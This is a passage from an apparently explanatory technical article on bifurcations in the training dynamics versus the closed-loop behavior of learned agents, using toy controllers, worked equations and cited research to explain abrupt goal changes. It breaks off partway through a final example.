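# Bifurcations in the learning process and bifurcations in the learned agent's behavior

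## Two dynamical systems in one trained agent

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time by a fixed rule, such as a swinging pendulum or a program that keeps updating a number. Training a machine-learning agent is a dynamical system, because each training step computes new values for the agent's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) from the old ones. The trained agent acting in its environment is a second dynamical system, because its actions change the environment and those changes affect what it does next. Either system can undergo a bifurcation, a qualitative change in where it ends up. A bifurcation in one can occur with or without a bifurcation in the other, so evidence of a sudden change in an agent means little unless we know which system it concerns.

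### A controller that holds a mass at a point

A controller has to hold a mass at position zero on a straight track. It reads the mass's position p and velocity v and applies the force u = −k₁p − k₂v. Its only parameters are the gains k₁, which acts like the stiffness of a spring pulling the mass toward zero, and k₂, which acts like friction. In *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, Ger and Barak (2025) gave a version of this task to a recurrent neural network, whose internal state carries over from one moment to the next.

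To watch the controller operate, fix the gains, put the mass somewhere and let go. For a mass of one unit, p' = v and v' = −k₁p − k₂v, where the prime means a rate of change. If both gains are positive, the mass comes to rest at zero from any starting position and velocity. Write x for the joint state of agent and environment and θ for the agent's parameters, and the closed-loop behavior takes the general form

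x' = F(x; θ).

An agent runs in closed loop when its outputs affect its later inputs, and in open loop when they don't. If the agent has a memory, x includes it. In Ger and Barak's experiment, the joint state contains the position and velocity of the mass and the activity of 100 network units. Ger and Barak also trained a second copy of their network in open loop, by having it imitate another network's responses to random inputs. That copy also has a closed-loop behavior, which appears when it is connected to the mass.

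Training is a different motion. Suppose the loss L adds up squared position, squared velocity and squared force over time, averaged over starting states that vary in both position and velocity. Training moves the gains in the direction that lowers L fastest:

θ' = −∇L(θ; λ).

Here λ stands for the training settings, which in this example include the penalty on force and the spread of starting states. The equation describes a gradient flow, an idealization of real training, which takes discrete and usually noisy steps. For the mass, the flow from any pair of positive gains ends at k₁ = 1 and k₂ = √3 ≈ 1.73. Quadrupling the penalty on force moves the end point to k₁ = 0.5 and k₂ ≈ 1.12.

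The primes in the two equations refer to different clocks. Liu (2026), in *Boundary Collisions and Weak Excitation in LQR Policy-Gradient Flows*, writes out both motions for linear controllers of this kind and keeps "optimization time" apart from physical time. The parameters θ appear in both equations, and they play a different part in each. In the learning process θ is the state, the thing that moves. In the closed-loop behavior θ stays put and determines where x goes. (Agents that go on learning while they act break this assumption, and need a description of their own.)

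The loss never rises along a gradient flow, so the parameters cannot leave a point and later return to it. F has no such constraint, so a mass under a badly tuned controller can oscillate forever, or swing wider and wider.

### Attractors and bifurcations

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which a system returns from all nearby starting points, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. The mass at rest at zero is an attractor of the closed-loop behavior, and the gains (1, 1.73) are an attractor of the learning process. These are points in different spaces, which is easy to forget when someone says that an agent "converged".

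An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system ends up on that attractor. A system can have several attractors, each with its own basin. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using a two-unit recurrent network. At one setting of its parameters, the network can settle into either a cycle of two states or a cycle of three, depending only on its starting state. Both cycles are attractors, so an attractor does not have to be a single resting state.

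A saddle is an equilibrium that attracts from some directions and repels in others. For example, a ball rolling down a ridge toward a mountain pass heads for the pass, but a slight sideways error sends it into one of the valleys. If k₁ is negative and the controller pushes the mass away from zero, then zero is a saddle, and the mass comes to rest there only if its initial velocity is exactly right. Learning processes also have saddles, and training slows near one and then speeds up, which can look abrupt on a loss curve even though no bifurcation has occurred.

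A control parameter is a quantity that stays fixed while a system runs and determines which attractors the system has. A bifurcation is a qualitative change in the attractors, or in their stability, as a control parameter passes a critical value. For example, a plastic ruler standing on end stays straight as weight is added to its top, until the load passes a critical value and the ruler bows to one side.

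Two kinds of bifurcation recur throughout the subject. In a fold, an attractor meets an unstable equilibrium and both disappear. The standard equation is x' = μ − x², which has one stable and one unstable equilibrium when μ is positive and none when μ is negative. In the usual form of the pitchfork, an attractor loses its stability and two new attractors branch off from it, one on each side. The standard equation is x' = μx − x³, whose new equilibria are at ±√μ when μ is positive.

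Both can happen to the mass if the track pushes back with a force −p³, which keeps the mass from running away. A pitchfork occurs as k₁ falls below zero. Two new resting places appear at the old one and gradually move away from it. The mass settles 0.2 to the left or right of zero at k₁ = −0.04, and 1 unit away at k₁ = −1. A fold can occur if k₁ stays at −1 and the controller gets a third parameter, a constant push d to the right. As d grows from zero, the left resting place moves from −1 to about −0.58, then vanishes when d passes 0.385. A mass resting there travels to about 1.15, so a change in d from 0.38 to 0.39 is enough to move it to the other side of zero.

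Each system has its own control parameters, so each has its own bifurcations. A learning bifurcation is a change in the attractors of training as λ varies, and a behavioral bifurcation is a change in the attractors of the closed-loop behavior as θ varies. Because θ moves during training, a single run with constant λ can take an agent through a behavioral bifurcation. A learning bifurcation appears only when λ changes, between runs or partway through one.

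### Borders in parameter space

The bifurcation set contains the parameter values at which the closed-loop behavior bifurcates. It divides parameter space into regions of qualitatively similar behavior. Eisenmann and colleagues note that the parameter space of any dynamical system has this structure. On the plain track, without the extra −p³ force, the mass comes to rest at zero only when both gains are positive. The edges of this region, k₁ = 0 and k₂ = 0, form the bifurcation set. The resting point turns into a saddle when k₁ drops below zero. When k₂ drops below zero, the friction changes sign and the swings grow.

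For linear controllers with a quadratic cost, the standard answer is that training cannot cross such a border. Gießler, Jané-Soneira and Hohmann (2026) summarize the theory in *Towards Optimal Passive Feedback Control of LTI Systems under LQR Performance*. The stabilizing gains form a single connected region, and a gradient flow that starts inside it stays inside and converges to the optimal gain. As the gains approach the border, some disturbance takes longer and longer to die out, so its accumulated cost grows without limit. Gradient flow can only decrease the cost, so it never reaches the border.

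Liu shows that the wall depends on the training setting λ, in particular on the starting states. Suppose the training starts never disturb the system in some direction. Near the border, one pattern of motion in the closed loop decays at a rate y close to zero. This pattern adds an amount proportional to E/y to the cost, where E measures how strongly the training starts excite it. If E stays above some positive value, the cost grows without bound as y approaches zero. But E also depends on the gains. If the flow moves the gains so that E shrinks like y², the added cost shrinks like y, and the total cost can keep falling all the way to the border.

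Liu gives a two-variable system in which this happens. One variable is unstable without control, and the initial states used in training displace only the other. From every initial gain in an open region, the exact gradient flow reaches the stability border after a finite amount of training, with y closing at a rate that approaches 15/4 per unit of optimization time. This requires initial states that leave one direction entirely unexcited, which may be rare in real training data. Liu also considers initial states that excite the missing direction with a small strength ε. The controller then stays stable throughout training, but near such a collision its smallest decay rate is only of order √ε, so excitation a hundred times weaker leaves about a tenth of the margin.

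So a smoothly falling loss is no guarantee that the closed-loop behavior keeps its attractor, even in a system as tame as this one.

### In what sense an attractor is a goal

Alex Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) gives a reason to call a resting point a goal. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin, and that keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. People building a house from a blueprint fit the definition because if someone removes a wall overnight, they put it back. A satellite does not fit, because after a nudge it follows a new orbit. A bottle cap does not fit either, because although it keeps the water in, a drop placed outside the bottle has no tendency to return.

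Flint points out in the essay that the target set is an attractor in the vocabulary of dynamical systems. An attractor of the closed-loop behavior is therefore the agent's behavioral target, which is what "goal" means here. An abrupt goal change is a large change in the behavioral target within a short stretch of training.

Flint looks at the whole physical system without assuming that it splits into an optimizer and a thing being optimized. A growing tree, for example, has a target but no such split. If a steady wind pushes the mass on the plain track with force w, the mass comes to rest at w/k₁ instead of zero, even though the controller is the same. The target is therefore a property of the agent and its environment together, and a claim that training has changed it only makes sense if the environment is held constant.

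Flint also asks how easily one can redirect an optimizing system. Changing a few memory registers in a robot that carries a vase to one spot can make it carry the vase to another spot just as reliably. No comparably small change redirects a ball rolling into a valley. Training constantly makes small changes to an agent's parameters, so the agents of interest here are those that resemble the robot.

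Another of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its estimate halfway through, it still reaches the same answer. By this standard, the learning process is also an optimizing system, with low-loss parameters as its target. The other system's target is the mass at zero, which training produces only as a by-product of seeking low loss.

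This is a weak sense of "goal". The mass controller consists of two numbers, and neither represents the point zero or an intention to reach it. A metal bar whose temperature evens out also meets, or nearly meets, Flint's definition. The note *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring optimization". Most definitions would count any path inside a basin of attraction as optimizing, whereas people usually care about optimization that is surprising or impressive. The weak sense also excludes some aims, such as going ever faster, that have no end state. But it can be tested: one can push the system, see where it returns, and repeat this at different points in training, without first settling what the agent represents.

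The distinction between the learning process and the learned agent's behavior differs from a well-known two-level distinction in AI safety research. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call the training algorithm the base optimizer. They call the model it produces a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer, if the model itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Whether a model qualifies depends on its internal workings, not its behavior.

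The distinction between the learning process and closed-loop behavior applies even when the trained agent is not an optimizer. The mass controller has an attractor, a basin and a bifurcation set, but Hubinger and colleagues would not count it as an optimizer because it does not search or represent an objective. A learned optimizer acting in an environment may also have all three. Its behavioral target can differ from its internal objective, for instance when it pursues an objective that it never achieves, so evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the other.

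A target can also move without a bifurcation. In the steady wind the mass rests at w/k₁, so if training lowers k₁ from 1 to 0.1, the resting point ends up ten times as far out, with no qualitative change in the closed-loop behavior. If that happens within a few training steps, it is still an abrupt goal change. When training or behavior changes suddenly, we therefore need to find out both which of the two systems changed and whether the target moved.

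## How a sudden change at one level can occur with or without one at the other

The mass on its track is enough to show how the two kinds of bifurcation combine. Take the version with the extra −p³ force, k₁ = −1 and a constant push, and make the friction so heavy that the mass creeps instead of swinging. In suitable units of time, its position x follows

x' = θ + x − x³,

where θ is the push and the only parameter that training adjusts. For θ between −0.385 and 0.385 the mass has two targets, one on each side of zero, and an unstable equilibrium between them separates their basins. Beyond either limit only one target is left.

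The worked cases assume that behavior settles much faster than learning moves. Kuehn (2011), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, makes this precise by writing both motions on one clock:

x' = F(x, θ), θ' = εG(x, θ),

with ε small. Setting ε to zero freezes the parameters and gives back the closed-loop behavior of a fixed agent. For small positive ε, a result called Fenichel's theorem applies. As long as the moving target stays firmly stable, the agent can follow it at a distance of order ε. So we can track the target instead of the agent, and look closely only where the target loses its stability.

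### Smooth learning, abrupt goal change

Suppose the agent learns by copying a teacher that pushes with a constant force of 0.6. The loss is L = ½(θ − 0.6)², whose only stationary point is its minimum. Starting from θ = 0, gradient flow gives θ = 0.6(1 − e⁻ᵗ), where t is training time, and the loss falls as 0.18e⁻²ᵗ.

The mass starts at the left target, x = −1. At t = 0.41, the push has reached 0.2 and the target has moved to −0.88. At t = 0.69, the push is 0.3 and the target is at −0.79. At t ≈ 1.03, the push passes 0.385, the left target disappears in a fold at −0.58, and the mass travels to 1.15. It ends at 1.22 as training converges.

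The loss curve shows no sudden change at that moment. The loss has fallen to 0.023 by then and keeps shrinking by the same fraction per unit of time as at the start. For linear controllers with a quadratic cost, rising cost normally keeps training away from such a border. Here the loss includes the push but not the position of the mass, so no such rise keeps training away.

The fast-settling assumption always fails very close to a fold. Thompson and Sieber (2010), in *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation*, require the parameter to drift much more slowly than the system recovers from small disturbances, and note that this cannot hold right up to the bifurcation. The mass recovers at a rate of 3x² − 1, which falls from 2 at the start of training to 0.19 at θ = 0.38 and zero at the fold. If behavior runs a thousand times faster than learning, the mass leaves when θ is about 0.392 instead of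 0.385, a delay of about 0.03 units of training time, which is too short to matter here. With much faster learning, an agent can lose a target that never disappears, which Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, call rate-dependent tipping.

Reversing a change to the parameters doesn't necessarily restore the earlier goal. If the agent is retrained to θ = 0, where it began, the mass comes to rest at 1, because the right-hand target exists at every θ along the way back. Training would have to take θ below −0.385 to return the mass to the left. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Thompson and Sieber class the fold among the "dangerous" bifurcations, which combine a sudden jump with hysteresis.

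The behavior of an agent that starts at x = 1 does not change suddenly during the same training. Its target drifts from 1 to 1.22, while the other target, which it wasn't using, vanishes. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) similarly point out in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* that a bifurcation in a network is a global event, and that it has no local effect if the system is in the basin of an attractor that survives unchanged.

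### A behavioral bifurcation with a gradual change

A bifurcation can also alter the target the agent is using without making it jump. Replace the behavior with

x' = θx − x³

and let training raise θ steadily through zero. In this pitchfork the target at zero loses its stability, and the new ones, at ±√θ, move away from it steeply at first but continuously. Kuehn defines a critical transition as a switch from slow motion along an attractor to fast motion away from it. He shows that a fold meets the definition and that this kind of pitchfork does not.

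Whether the change is abrupt depends on the sign of the cubic term. With x' = θx + x³ − x⁵, the target at zero also loses its stability at θ = 0, but the nearest stable states are at ±1, so the mass jumps. It doesn't return to zero until θ has fallen to −0.25. Knowing that a bifurcation occurred is therefore not enough to predict an abrupt goal change, even when the bifurcation affects the agent's current target.

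In the gradual case, zero remains an equilibrium after it becomes unstable, so a mass almost exactly on it takes time to leave. Its distance η from zero obeys η' = θη while η is small, so η shrinks until θ reaches zero and only then starts to grow. If θ rises at a constant rate from −0.5 and nothing disturbs the mass, η regains its original size only when θ is about 0.5. By then the new targets are 0.71 away, and the agent moves to one of them late and rapidly, even though the targets themselves moved continuously.

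Cantisán, Yanchuk and colleagues (2023), in *Rate and memory effects in bifurcation-induced tipping*, studied this delay in several standard systems. It grew with the drift rate and with the distance between the starting value and the bifurcation. When the drift was slow enough for small noise, even a computer's rounding error, to have an effect, the delay no longer depended on the starting value and shrank as the square root of the drift rate. In that regime, training that moves θ a hundred times more slowly overshoots by a tenth as much. Real training is noisy, so such long delays are probably uncommon, but the smooth √θ curve is still the limiting case for slow learning.

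### A learning bifurcation without a behavioral one

Now put the fold in the learning process. Let the loss be L = θ⁴/4 − θ²/2 − λθ, where λ is a training setting such as the share of one kind of data. Gradient flow gives

θ' = θ − θ³ + λ.

This is the same equation as for the mass, but now the parameter θ moves and the training setting λ is the control parameter. The loss has two minima while λ is small, and the left one disappears at λ ≈ 0.385. If training sits in the left minimum as λ slowly rises past this value, θ then moves from −0.58 to 1.15 and the loss drops by 0.75. Separate runs can reveal the same bifurcation. Two runs from θ = −1, with λ = 0.38 and λ = 0.39, end at θ = −0.63 and θ = 1.16 respectively.

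Give the agent the simplest possible behavior,

x' = −(x − g(θ)),

which has exactly one attractor, x = g(θ), for every θ. The mass approaches it at the same rate whatever θ is, so no behavioral bifurcation can occur.

If g(θ) = θ, the target jumps from −0.58 to 1.15. The goal changes abruptly without a behavioral bifurcation, because the target follows a parameter that moved a long way in a short time.

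If g(θ) = θ³ − θ, the target is 0.385 both before and after the jump. This is because θ can settle only where θ³ − θ = λ, so the target equals λ whenever θ has settled. During the jump, θ passes through 0.58, where g is −0.385, so the target dips and then recovers, spending about 2.7 units of training time below 0.2. Evaluating the agent before and after the jump would show the same goal, but evaluating it during the jump would not. The loss curve, including its sudden drop, is identical for both choices of g.

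The second choice may look contrived, but ordinary neural networks also have distant parameter settings with the same behavior. The output of a layer of hidden units is a sum,

Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·s + bⱼ),

where s is the input, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and each unit j has its own weights wⱼ and aⱼ and its own bias bⱼ. Reordering the terms of a sum leaves its value alone. Swapping two units along with all their weights therefore leaves the policy, the agent's rule for turning inputs into actions, exactly as it was. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets this out formally, and adds a continuous version for some activation functions: multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings.

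*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) contains a two-weight example that shows what this does to training:

L(w₁, w₂) = log(½((w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + (w₁w₂ − 2)²) + 1).

The minima are at (1, 2) and (2, 1), with a saddle between them at w₁ = w₂ ≈ 1.44. On the line w₁ = w₂, the gradient has no component perpendicular to the line, so gradient flow cannot cross it, and weights that start on either side converge to the minimum on that side. If the weights belong to a policy such as u = tanh(w₁s) + tanh(w₂s), both minima give the same policy and therefore the same behavioral targets.

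To get a learning bifurcation, replace the 2 in the loss with a training setting c. For c slightly above 2.25 there is one minimum, with equal weights. As c falls below 2.25 that minimum turns into a saddle, and two minima branch off with weights 1.5 ± √(2.25 − c). This is a pitchfork of the learning process. Tiny differences in the starting weights decide which branch training takes, and the agent behaves identically either way. The policy that the two branches share changes continuously with c, so the target won't jump unless the policy happens to cross a behavioral border as well. (Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is another setting that can make units merge or separate.)

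However, this symmetry can't reproduce the fold, because a setting that treats all hidden units alike cannot remove the minimum at (1, 2) and leave the one at (2, 1). Training can move from one copy to the other only if something, such as a large noisy step, treats the units differently. Still, the symmetry shows that distance in parameter space is a poor measure of change in behavior. According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), networks trained on the same data from different starts lie far apart but compute similar functions, and some work suggests that reordering their units brings them close together.

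### Both at once

Combine the learning process that has a fold with the first behavior:

θ' = θ − θ³ + λ, x' = θ + x − x³.

Just before λ reaches 0.385, θ is at a minimum of the loss near −0.58, and the mass has a single target at about −1.21. Then that minimum disappears and θ starts to increase. At θ = −0.385, a second target appears on the right, with no effect on the mass. At θ = 0.385, the left target disappears and the mass moves to the right one. When θ stops at 1.15, the mass is at 1.36.

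One learning bifurcation has taken the agent through two behavioral bifurcations, and only the second moved the mass. The loss again drops by 0.75, as it did for the agent whose goal returned to where it started. So a drop in the loss, even one from a true learning bifurcation, does not by itself indicate the size of a goal change.

### How behavior acts back on learning

In all of these cases the loss depends on θ alone. In closed-loop training it often depends on where the agent ends up. Write x* for the settled state. It satisfies F(x*, θ) = 0, and differentiating this equation gives its sensitivity to the parameters:

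dx*/dθ = −(∂F/∂x)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ.

With several state variables, ∂F/∂x is a matrix and the exponent means its inverse. At a fold this matrix has a zero eigenvalue, so it has no inverse, and the sensitivity grows without limit as θ approaches the fold. For the mass, the sensitivity equals 1/(3x*² − 1), which is 0.5 at θ = 0 and 5.2 at θ = 0.38.

Suppose the loss is L = ½(x* − 1.2)², which is lowest when the resting place x* is 1.2. Starting from the left target, gradient flow moves θ at a speed of 1.1 when θ = 0 and 9.6 when θ = 0.38. At the fold, the loss drops from 1.58 to 0.001, and just beyond it θ moves at only 0.015. The loss therefore falls faster and faster, drops suddenly, and then nearly levels off, although the training settings never changed and no learning bifurcation occurred.

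If the desired resting place is changed to −0.5, training never settles, because every equilibrium between −0.58 and 0.58 is unstable, whatever the value of θ. Training raises θ to the fold, the mass crosses to 1.15, and the gradient reverses. θ then falls, but the mass stays on the right until θ reaches −0.385. The mass then drops to −1.15 and the cycle starts again. Gradient flow on a fixed loss could not cycle this way, but here the loss depends on which stable equilibrium the mass occupies as well as on θ. Eisenmann and colleagues credit Doya with an early observation of the underlying problem, which is that behavior changes discretely across a bifurcation, so the desired output may be unreachable even in principle.

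In *Learning fixed points of recurrent neural networks by reparameterizing the network model*, Zhu and Rosenbaum (2023) trained networks on their settled states and derived a gradient that contains the same inverse. In their linear example, the loss was well behaved where the settled states were stable and had high, intricate ridges outside that region. They also trained a 300-unit network to classify handwritten digits. Large learning rates made the loss jump erratically, and at the two largest the settled states became unstable. When Zhu and Rosenbaum changed the coordinates in which training takes its steps, the states stayed stable at every learning rate they tried. The cliff's effect on training therefore depends partly on the optimizer, although the border in parameter space is a property of the agent and its environment.

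Eisenmann and colleagues prove that a bifurcation can make the loss gradient either diverge or vanish in recurrent networks built from piecewise-linear units. The gradient diverges if a stable state goes to infinity as one of its eigenvalues reaches 1, and it vanishes if a stable state undergoes a bifurcation by colliding with a border between two linear pieces. Gradients are well-behaved far from any bifurcation. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that they do not explode, however long the run, in networks that converge to a stable fixed point or cycle.

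A loss on imitated outputs need not have a cliff. For example, the loss ½(θ − 0.6)² has none, because it only compares the agent's push with the teacher's, and the mass never moves. A network with memory is more prone to cliffs, since its internal state feeds back on itself even when the environment does not. Pascanu and colleagues plot the error of a single recurrent unit after 50 steps with no input, and the error surface has a steep wall.

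When an agent learns several tasks at once, a bifurcation can also decide which of them improve. Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, analyze recurrent networks near the standard one-parameter bifurcations. Close enough to one, a single pattern of change in the network's state can dominate the effect of any parameter update. Let aₘ measure how strongly the loss Lₘ of task m responds to that pattern, and let a be the sum over tasks. Then, approximately,

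dLₘ/dt = −c aₘ a,

where c is positive. With two tasks whose values are 3 and −1, a is 2, so the first loss falls at a rate of 6c and the second rises at 2c. Gradient descent lowers the total while making one task worse. The approximation is local, and it can fail when bifurcations lie close together or when other patterns matter too. Hazelden and Shea-Brown also caution that a surge in sensitivity doesn't prove that a bifurcation occurred, since other slow dynamics can produce one.

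### Episode length and resets

So far we have assumed that the mass has enough time to settle and that it keeps its position while training changes θ. Both assumptions can fail when agents train in episodes, as many do. Episodes are short runs that each begin from a prescribed state.

When episodes are short, a fold can occur without a visible change in behavior. At θ = 0.39 the left target no longer exists, but a mass released at −1 still takes about 30 units of behavioral time to pass the target's former position, so episodes of 20 units don't show the change until θ is about 0.40. Short episodes also make the loss change steeply but continuously with θ instead of jumping. Hazelden and Shea-Brown find that near a bifurcation the sensitivity of the state can grow in proportion to elapsed time instead of leveling off, so longer episodes make the slope of the loss steeper.

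Resets have a larger effect, because the starting point determines the basin. If every episode starts at x = 0, the mass ends at the left target when θ is negative and at the right one when θ is positive, so its destination jumps from −1 to 1 as training increases θ through zero. The jump occurs because the boundary between the two basins crosses the starting point. No attractor appears, disappears or changes stability. If episodes start at x = −0.3 instead, the jump occurs at θ = 0.273, where the destination goes from −0.82 to 1.12.

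Resets also remove the hysteresis. When the position carries over, the mass moves right at θ = 0.385 and returns left at θ = −0.385. With resets to zero, it switches at θ = 0 in both directions, and with resets to −1, it switches at θ = 0.385 in both. The attractors are the same in every version. An agent that is reset during training but runs without interruption in use can therefore depend on its history in a way that did not appear during training.

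Pascanu and colleagues studied a network with one hidden unit, a fixed recurrent weight of 5 and an adjustable bias. Bifurcations occur at only two values of the bias, but the state can cross a basin boundary at a range of values. They conclude that crossing a bifurcation is neither necessary nor sufficient for an exploding gradient, whereas crossing a basin boundary is sufficient. *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (2025) likewise attributes abrupt changes in the abilities of recurrent networks to a broader set of events than bifurcations.

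The jump is less sharp when averaged over episodes with different starting points. If episodes start uniformly between −1 and 1, half of them end on the right when θ = 0, about 60% when θ = 0.2, about 79% just before the fold, and 100% just after it. The average would therefore shift gradually and then take a modest step, even though the destination from any single starting point changes abruptly.

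A related training method, teacher forcing, replaces a network's own previous state or output with the correct one. Pascanu and colleagues describe it as a way to start the model in the right regime and the right region of its state space. Eisenmann and colleagues prove that a generalized form of it eliminates certain bifurcations during training.

The table collects the worked cases. The position carries over in all of them except the last.

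| Case | Learning process | Closed-loop behavior | Where the agent settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss ½(θ − 0.6)²; x' = θ + x − x³, from x = −1 | No bifurcation | Fold at θ = 0.385 | Jumps from −0.58 to 1.15 |
| Same, from x = 1 | No bifurcation | Same fold, of the unused target | Drifts from 1 to 1.22 |
| θ rises through 0; x' = θx − x³ | No bifurcation | Pitchfork at θ = 0 | Moves continuously to ±√θ if learning is slow |
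| θ rises through 0; x' = θx + x³ − x⁵ | No bifurcation | Pitchfork at θ = 0, no stable state nearby | Jumps from 0 to 1 or −1 |
| θ' = θ − θ³ + λ; target θ | Fold at λ = 0.385 | No bifurcation | Jumps from −0.58 to 1.15 |
| Same learning process; target θ³ − θ | Fold at λ = 0.385 | No bifurcation | 0.385 before and after, with a dip to −0.385 |
| Two interchangeable hidden units | Pitchfork at c = 2.25 | No bifurcation, unless the shared policy crosses a border | Same on either branch |
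| θ' = θ − θ³ + λ; x' = θ + x − x³ | Fold at λ = 0.385 | Folds at θ = −0.385 and 0.385 | Goes from −1.21 to 1.36 |
| θ rises through 0; x' = θ + x − x³, reset to x = 0 | No bifurcation | No bifurcation; the basin boundary crosses the start | Jumps from −1 to 1 |

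## Plateaus, sudden drops and true bifurcations in the learning process

When a loss curve stays flat for a long time and then drops under fixed training settings, the usual cause is a saddle, not a bifurcation.

### A sudden drop without a bifurcation

Two weights are enough to produce the effect. A network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and training should bring the product to 1:

L = ½(1 − ab)².

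If both weights are zero, changing either one alone has no effect on the output, so gradient flow stays where it is. This equilibrium is a saddle, which attracts along the line a = −b and repels along a = b. If the weights start out equal, their product s = ab obeys

s' = 2s(1 − s).

Starting from s = 0.0001, the product reaches one half at t ≈ 4.6. At half that time it is only 0.01, and the loss has fallen from 0.50 to 0.49. The rise from 10% to 90% then takes about 2.2 units. The product grows at almost the same exponential rate during the plateau as at the start of the drop, but the loss barely changes while the product is tiny. The loss function has the same saddle and minima throughout, so no bifurcation occurs. Starting a hundred times closer to zero lengthens the plateau by 2.3 units and does not change the duration of the drop.

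Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found exact solutions for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. The solutions show long plateaus followed by rapid transitions to lower error. The loss can fall in many such steps. For example, if a network learns two independent patterns, the product of the weights for each pattern, s, follows s' = 2s(σ − s), where σ is the pattern's strength and the value s should reach. If the strengths are 1 and 0.5 and both products start at 0.0001, the stronger pattern is half learned at t = 4.6 and the weaker one at t = 8.5. The loss falls from 0.625 to 0.125, levels off, and then falls to zero. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, review later work that describes this as "saddle-to-saddle" dynamics and extends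 it to some nonlinear models.

A saddle passage can still cause an abrupt goal change. Give the two-weight network the closed-loop behavior

x' = (½ − s)x − x³,

whose targets are at ±√(½ − s) while s is below one half and at zero afterwards. In the first 3.5 units of training the right-hand target moves only from 0.71 to 0.63. In the next 1.1 units it moves all the way to zero. A behavioral bifurcation occurs there, but the learning process has none.

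Staged learning in animals may have a similar explanation. Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe (2025), in *Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks*, trained mice in a virtual corridor with two possible reward zones, one near and one far. A wall pattern at the start indicated which zone would give water for a lick. The mice first licked everywhere and then only in the two zones. Later they still licked in the near zone but skipped the far one if they had already been rewarded. Finally they used the wall pattern.

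It is natural to read this as an animal testing one hypothesis after another. However, a two-layer network trained by gradient descent went through the same four strategies, and it had no explicit hypotheses to test. Boyd-Meredith and colleagues tracked the quantity

Q = ½|∇L|²,

which falls as the parameters approach an equilibrium and rises as they leave a saddle. In the two-weight example, Q starts at 0.0001, peaks at 0.15 when t ≈ 4.3 and then falls back toward zero. In the network trained on the mouse task, Q dipped and rose around the changes of strategy.

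The match between mice and network depended partly on how the experimenters encoded the inputs. The network licked everywhere only if it had an input that was always on, and it skipped the far zone only if it had an input that recorded an earlier reward. The evidence for saddles is also indirect. Boyd-Meredith and colleagues propose finding them by descending on Q instead of L, but they demonstrate the method only on a chain of two linear neurons, the same system as the two-weight network above. They also call the separation of weight trajectories on the two sides of the saddle a "bifurcation", but it comes from different starting weights while the loss function stays the same, so it isn't a bifurcation in the sense used here.

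Real training takes finite steps, which introduce additional bifurcations. In the two-weight network, for example, the minimum at a = b = 1 becomes unstable when the step size exceeds 1.

### Weight decay can remove what a network has learned

To get a true learning bifurcation, add weight decay with an adjustable strength λ:

L = ½(1 − ab)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²).

With equal weights, gradient flow is now

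a' = (1 − λ)a − a³.

This is the standard pitchfork equation with μ = 1 − λ. For λ below 1, training settles at a = ±√(1 − λ), and the learned product is 1 − λ. The product falls linearly as λ increases and reaches zero at λ = 1, where the saddle at zero becomes a minimum. This is therefore a true learning bifurcation, although what the network learns changes continuously with λ.

A third weight changes that. Write k = w₁w₂w₃ for the product and let

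L = ½(1 − k)² + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²).

With equal weights, an equilibrium with a positive product has to satisfy

λ = k^(1/3) (1 − k).

The right-hand side is largest at k = 0.25, where it equals about 0.472. For smaller λ there are two solutions, a minimum at the larger k and a saddle at the smaller k. They meet at λ ≈ 0.47 and disappear in a fold, and the product falls from 0.25 to 0. The network loses everything it has learned, and the prediction error ½(1 − k)² rises from 0.28 to 0.50. The total loss drops from 0.56 to 0.50, so someone watching only the total loss would see a small improvement.

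Lowering λ afterwards doesn't bring the product back. Near zero, weight decay pulls on the weights in proportion to their size, while the pull toward the correct product is proportional to the square of their size. Zero therefore remains a minimum for every positive λ, and only a large enough disturbance can move the weights out of it.

Training is slow near both the fold and a saddle, but the delay depends on different things. If λ exceeds the critical value by a small amount δ, a network that starts with larger weights takes about 3.2/√δ units of time to collapse. That is roughly 32 units at δ = 0.01 and 320 at δ = 0.0001. The length of a saddle plateau depends on the logarithm of the starting distance, so changing the training setting slightly has little effect on it. Repeating the run with slightly different settings and initial weights can therefore give evidence about the cause of a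 plateau.

In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Ziyin and Ueda (2022) prove a general version of this result for linear networks with weight decay and noisy units. Without a hidden layer there is no transition. With one hidden layer, as in the two-weight example, the transition is continuous, and with two or more it is discontinuous. Their experiments show the same transitions in nonlinear networks of the same depth.

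Ziyin and Ueda define learning as finding the global minimum of the loss, so their transition is the point where that minimum moves from one place to another, not the fold. In the three-weight example this happens at λ ≈ 0.397, where the minimum at k = 0.5 and the minimum at zero have the same loss. Gradient flow follows the local slope, so it does not switch minima there. A network that has learned a nonzero product keeps a nonzero product until the fold at λ ≈ 0.472, and a network that starts near zero stays near zero on both sides of 0.397. *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks* reports a similar gap for a single unit. As a parameter that weights error against entropy increases, a second, low-error state appears at about 12 but becomes globally stable only at about 15.

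To see what the fold does to a goal, let the three-weight product control the behavior

x' = (c − k)x − x³,

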